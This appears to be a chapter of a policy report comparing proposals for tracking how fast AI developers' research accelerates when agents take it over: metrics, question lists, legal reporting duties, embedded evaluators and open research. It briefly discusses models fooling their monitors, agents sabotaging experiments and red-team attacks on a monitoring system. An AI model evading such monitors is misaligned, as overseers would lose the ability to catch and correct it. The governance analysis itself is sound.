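None of the regulators in that example had a right to a figure for the pace of research. Researchers, advocacy groups and some people at the developers have suggested ways to provide such a figure. The mildest proposals would add a few percentages to a regular report, and the most intrusive would give outsiders access to the research itself. All of them can be tested on the same developer, which hands its research to an unreleased model on 1 January 2027 and doubles its pace by 30 June.

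### Indicators a developer could report

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automated research and rate how hard each would be to collect and how commercially sensitive it is. The table lists the nine that bear most on how much research AI does and how fast the research goes.

| Metric | What it could detect | How it could mislead | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on research benchmarks | Models becoming able to take over research | Answers leak into training data, and the tests leave out messy work | Low |
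| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Faster progress | The cause of the gain stays unknown | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | Time that AI saves | People guess, and stop counting tasks they no longer do | Low |
| Researchers' time, tracked by software | A shift from writing code to checking AI's code | Company priorities may have changed | Low to moderate |
| Number of researchers | AI replacing staff | Hiring may continue until automation is nearly complete | Moderate to high |
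| Division of compute between uses | More work by internal agents | Developers may sort jobs differently | High |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Chips replacing people | Bigger training runs have the same effect | Moderate |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | AI helping to choose the research | Staff may understate AI's role | High |
| List of actions agents may take | Agents working without approval | Practice may differ from the rules | Moderate to high |

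Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring the pace of research. If a developer needs half as much compute as a year ago to reach the same benchmark score, its efficiency has doubled. Forethought estimated that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year, or by 67%. Suppose this rate doubles when the pace of research does.

Chan and colleagues suggest a year-on-year figure, which would respond slowly in the example. The year to 30 June 2027 would contain six ordinary months and six months in which the developer made nine months of progress. With 15 months of progress in 12, the compute needed would fall by 75% instead of the usual 67%. A reader would infer a pace of 1.25x when the current pace was already 2x. A quarterly figure would show the change more clearly. The compute needed falls by 24% in an ordinary quarter, but would fall by 29% in the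 first quarter and 38% in the second. Measurement error could still hide the first quarter's difference.

The metric doesn't separate better software from bigger training runs. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind current language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute. A developer that only trained larger models could therefore seem to be improving its methods faster. Good measurements may also require training extra models that nobody will use, although partial estimates from existing runs would cost much less.

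How a developer divides its compute would show more directly whether agents had taken over the work. Chan and colleagues would compare inference for internal use with inference for customers. If both double, the company has probably just grown, but if only internal use grows, staff are probably handing more work to agents. Developers already track their compute closely to control costs, so the difficult part is deciding what each job is for. A developer that wanted a lower figure could classify some of its agents' research as product development.

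Compute's share of research spending is easier to calculate, but it works poorly when a developer automates research using chips it already has. If a developer spends $2 billion a year on research compute and $1 billion on the rest of its research, compute's share is 67%. Moving half of the research chips from people's experiments to agents doesn't change that share.

The number of researchers could also be misleading, because people who direct agents may become more valuable until the agents can manage without them. Chan and colleagues would also ask staff about AI's role each time the company approves a major training run or divides up its compute. Staff might answer, for example, that they adopted an AI's recommendation without significant changes. Such answers could reveal that staff were giving up the decisions they still make in the research cycle described earlier, but they might not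 like to admit it.

Most of the other metrics concern oversight, such as how often the company's checks catch an agent told to sabotage an experiment, and how often AI-written code has defects. These figures could show whether people are keeping up with the agents' work, but not whether the next model will arrive sooner.

Toner and colleagues suggest some figures that address the authorship problem more directly. A developer could report how much compute goes to AI-designed experiments and how much to human-designed ones, or the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author. Neither figure could be obtained by metering power. But the developer would decide who deserved the credit, and it might be hard to separate the contributions of an engineer and an agent who had worked on an idea together for a week.

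Toner and colleagues mark only two of the signs they list from inside companies as both especially valuable and easy to collect now: measurements of research progress and researchers' own impressions. They also arrange research tasks as a ladder, from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. In January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. They warn that there may be little evidence of progress on the upper rungs until shortly before full automation.

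A related weakness of automation figures is that a small rise can hide a large change in the possible speedup. Suppose agents do 95% of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and people do the rest at their old speed. Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 20x. If agents then learn to do the last 5%, the reported figure rises by only five points, but that limit disappears. Chan and colleagues also warn that many of their metrics record automation after it has happened, when there may be less time to respond.

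### Lists of questions

An indicator gives one number, and a reader may need to know much more to interpret it. Charnock and colleagues therefore drew up four categories of questions about the models that developers use internally.

| Category | Example question | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What proportion of internal inference goes to internally deployed models? | Competitors could infer the developer's strategy or speed up in response |
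| Usage | Do agents usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? | The answers could reveal how the developer organises its research |
| Safety mitigations | Has the developer tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors? | Attackers or a misaligned model could learn about weak points |
| Governance | Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior are they? | Embarrassing answers could discourage a company from examining itself |

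The proportion of internal inference could be a good measure of automation if it were defined more tightly. Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment by task, so a public model that maintains training code counts, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the figure as a comparison between internally deployed models and public ones. Suppose 60% of a developer's internal inference runs on an unreleased research model, 30% on a public model that maintains training code, and 10% on a public model that drafts emails. The developer could defend an answer of 90% under the first definition or 60% under the second.

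The share also depends on the unit, and the paper would allow operations, hours of chip time or tokens. If the unreleased model needs ten times as much chip time per token as the public models, and produces as many tokens as they do combined, its share is 50% by tokens and 91% by chip time. A developer could choose whichever unit looked better, unless the rules fixed it in advance.

Even a well-defined share might not reveal an acceleration. If all internal inference grew tenfold and its division between models stayed the same, the share wouldn't change. Comparing internal inference with the developer's other compute, as Chan and colleagues suggest, would reveal the growth. The share would also be an average over only the month before publication, so with a report every 90 days, it would leave out about two thirds of the developer's activity.

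Charnock and colleagues accept that the full list may be too much for some companies, and choose four questions to ask first. These cover the worrying behaviours the developer monitors, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, what safeguards they have, and what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews. None is about the pace of research or the division of compute.

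The question about human review might still help show how many changes agents are making. If experts reviewed 80% of changes in January and 20% in June, agents would probably be making many more of them by June. The question about abilities could reveal a widening gap between the internal and public models, although answers need only describe those abilities "broadly".

The main objection to answering such questions is that the answers could reveal trade secrets. If a developer reported a sudden change in how it uses its chips, competitors might infer that a large training run had begun, months before any release. Charnock and colleagues suggest sending sensitive answers to auditors and regulators first and publishing them after a delay. Developers could also publish relative figures. Saying that internal inference had tripled since January, for example, wouldn't reveal how many chips it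 used. OpenAI has already announced a relative figure for its internal coding inference.

A second worry is that rivals will speed up when they see the figures. If one developer reports that agents have taken over half its research compute, others may feel they have to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would keep any figure likely to have this effect out of public reports. This is sensible for detailed figures, but the case for withholding a headline rate is weaker now that METR has published one for Anthropic. Regular reports might also reduce the pressure to race if they showed that a feared competitor was no faster than anyone else.

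Secrecy is easier to justify for safeguards, because a description of exactly what a monitor looks for could help an attacker, or a model, evade it. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish general accounts of how they train their models to behave well, and share the details of monitors only with trusted outsiders through secure channels.

They expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a procedure. They don't estimate the cost, but developers that test their models before release already have much of the material. Repeating difficult benchmarks every 90 days would be more of a burden, and less useful once the best models score near the maximum.

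A false answer is harder to deal with. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later count against them. Chan and colleagues are less confident because a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. Their concern seems justified for questions about pace, because a record can embarrass a company only if someone later obtains better information. METR could object to Anthropic's public wording about the 2x threshold because it had also read the private report.

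### Duties to report

Developers can also stop giving voluntary answers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that federal law require regular reports on automated research. The requirement would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

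These developers would file confidential quarterly reports, based on metrics an auditor could check, and would describe how well people still oversee the automated work. They would have four business days to report a material change. Every safety framework would also have to address five risks, including automated research. A developer would have to say how it measures the risk, what result would make it respond and when it would notify the government.

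In the example, a regulator could learn of the handover by 7 January if the developer considered it a material change. The deadline is less useful if agents take over gradually. A developer that gave them one more task each week might never make a single change that seemed material. The regulator would then have its first chance to notice when the quarterly report arrived, around the end of March.

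The public would get an annual report of combined figures. Combining them protects individual companies but also hides the one moving fastest. If the report averaged five developers, and one had doubled its pace while the others had not changed, readers would see an acceleration of 1.2x.

*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported in September on a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described an ARI framework that would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models.

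A new federal law wouldn't necessarily require developers to report the pace of their research. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would adopt a transparency framework similar to California's and New York's, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. If the act copied those laws closely, a developer could still comply without reporting that its research had doubled in speed.

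The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, is more cautious than ARI about new duties. In August 2026 it recommended that developers publish information about trends in automated research, and that Congress require transparency about risk management, incidents and whistleblowing. It wants near-term policies that would be worthwhile even if automation proves harmless, and that avoid creating a regulatory system likely to be misused. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the leading developer Anthropic, welcomed the proposals in *Import AI 468* (2026) and compared them to adding pedals and sensors to a vehicle.

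Some critics fear that government oversight will turn into a requirement for permission. In Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, attacked the administration's unpublished plans for reviewing models as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He was talking about reviews before release, not quarterly statistics, but his criticism could also apply to ARI's wider plan, which would let senior officials order a developer to halt its work in an emergency. Such an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

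Toner and colleagues raise a more practical objection. Some people with government experience at their workshop said developers were already willing to share information informally. A legal duty might lead companies to put lawyers in charge of what they share, and a fixed list of questions might soon become outdated. Toner and colleagues suggest trying informal requests and voluntary partnerships where possible. If those failed, the government might be able to compel private disclosure under existing powers such as the Defense Production Act.

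This is a good reason to let a regulator change the questions without a new law, but a weaker reason to have no duty at all, since a company can stop sharing informally when its interests change. Confidentiality may preserve some of the candour that officials value, as the private version of Anthropic's August report suggests.

### Whether governments could use the reports

A government also needs people who can interpret what it receives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework because its most important requirements depend on methods that don't yet exist, including metrics for self-improvement. Developing these methods and a body of certified assessors would take years. Developers have most of the data, so they would probably have to help design the metrics, and they could favour ones that make them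 look good.

METR's experience suggests that this objection is right about precision, but that rough measurement is already possible. METR had no agreed standard, and different versions of its analysis gave accelerations from 1.1x to 2.9x. Even so, its staff learned far more than developers must reveal in the state summaries. A government could start with imperfect figures, as long as small differences between them didn't trigger automatic penalties.

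Money for staff looks like a smaller problem. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and the draft Great American AI Act would provide $100 million. At the staffing level METR used at Anthropic, continuously assessing five developers would take 12 or 13 people. But they would have to understand frontier research well enough to challenge the researchers, and developers compete to hire the same people. ARI therefore proposes giving the government special hiring authority.

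ARI expects the volume of work to become the main constraint as developers and models multiply. It would eventually allow accredited private organisations to do some of the checking. At first, the developer would choose one for each area of risk, and government examiners would also do the checks. Later, the government would assign a second private organisation and check only a share of the cases itself. A developer could still choose a lenient assessor, but it would not control who else checked its work.

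### Evaluators inside the company

GovAI's September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion calls for auditors inside the leading developers, where they wouldn't have to wait for a report. It also calls for mandatory reports on the extent of automation, the pace of progress, the division of research spending and AI's role in high-stakes decisions. Clark and Pachocki, who helped write the paper, work at companies that the auditors would inspect.

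Two developers have promised something similar. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. METR's stay at Anthropic showed that an evaluator could measure the pace from inside, but it lasted only 11 weeks. An evaluator with lasting access would also be there for the next change.

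Access can reveal problems that a questionnaire would miss. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A company report on that system could not have listed weaknesses the company didn't know about. An evaluator interested in pace could ask to see the experiments behind a surprisingly low figure, or talk to the team that ran them.

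The same access makes theft a more serious concern. A laptop stolen from someone like Rein could contain instructions for evading the developer's defences, whereas a stolen quarterly report might contain a few percentages. Evaluators could reduce the risk by working only on the developer's machines and taking away only their conclusions, but this would make it harder for them to keep evidence if they later disagreed with the company.

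Reuters reported in October 2026 that developers were seeking control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic already had this control over METR's evidence, and defended it by saying that details of the speedup could help rivals go faster. A contract could address much of that concern by letting the developer remove research methods but not the estimated pace, its range of uncertainty or AI's contribution to it.

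ARI proposes a dedicated government team to examine developers' safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. A developer couldn't end the examinations by withdrawing an invitation, and examiners wouldn't need its permission to pass their findings to other officials. But the public might still learn nothing, because officials could keep the findings secret too.

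### Opening the research

The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" goes further and calls for full research transparency. If outsiders could see the experiments and their results as well as summary figures, they could judge the pace of research for themselves. They would no longer have to trust a developer's classification of its compute, or an evaluator's judgement about evidence that only the evaluator had seen.

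Trade secrets are the strongest objection to openness on this scale. Suppose a developer's agents find a way to train models with half as much compute. If the developer publishes the method, every competitor with enough chips can use it, so the disclosure speeds up AI progress. A company that was the only one to open its research would also give away its lead. Full transparency would be easier to accept if all the leading developers adopted it together and had also agreed to limit the pace of progress, since a stolen or copied idea would then matter less.

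Even with complete access, outsiders could struggle to keep up. A laboratory with thousands of agents could produce more experiments in a day than an outside team could study in a month. Outsiders might need their own agents to read the results, and those agents would probably be less capable than the developer's.

### A doubled pace under each proposal

The proposals would reveal different things about the developer in the example, at different times. The dates below assume that the developer answers honestly, that an evaluator is already inside in January, and that the evaluator begins a formal assessment on 1 April, which takes as long as METR's did.

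| Proposal | First sign that agents had taken over | First useful figure for the pace | Who would learn first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly efficiency figure | None | 30 June, showing only 1.25x | Whoever receives the figure |
| Quarterly efficiency figure | None | 30 June, showing an average of 1.75x for the quarter | Whoever receives the figure |
| Charnock and colleagues' full list | January if the developer reports the change at once, otherwise 1 April | None required | Regulators and trusted outsiders, with a summary for the public |
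| ARI's reporting duty | 7 January if the handover is material, otherwise around the end of March | Around 30 June, if the metrics include pace | Federal regulator |
| Embedded evaluator | January | About 18 June, with publication a week later | The evaluator |
| Full research transparency | January | As results accumulate in the spring | Anyone able to interpret the research |

The evaluator's estimate in June would probably be about 1.7x, the average pace since the beginning of April. If its uncertainty were proportionally as large as that of METR's main measurement, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3x to 2.5x. The range would probably be even wider, because METR had about a year of results after the change in pace and this evaluator would have less than three months.

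Every proposal that could detect the handover would do so well before anyone could reliably measure its effect. A government that waited for a convincing figure could not act until late June at the earliest. If it treated the handover itself as a reason to investigate, it could start in January, but would sometimes investigate developers whose agents turned out to make little difference.
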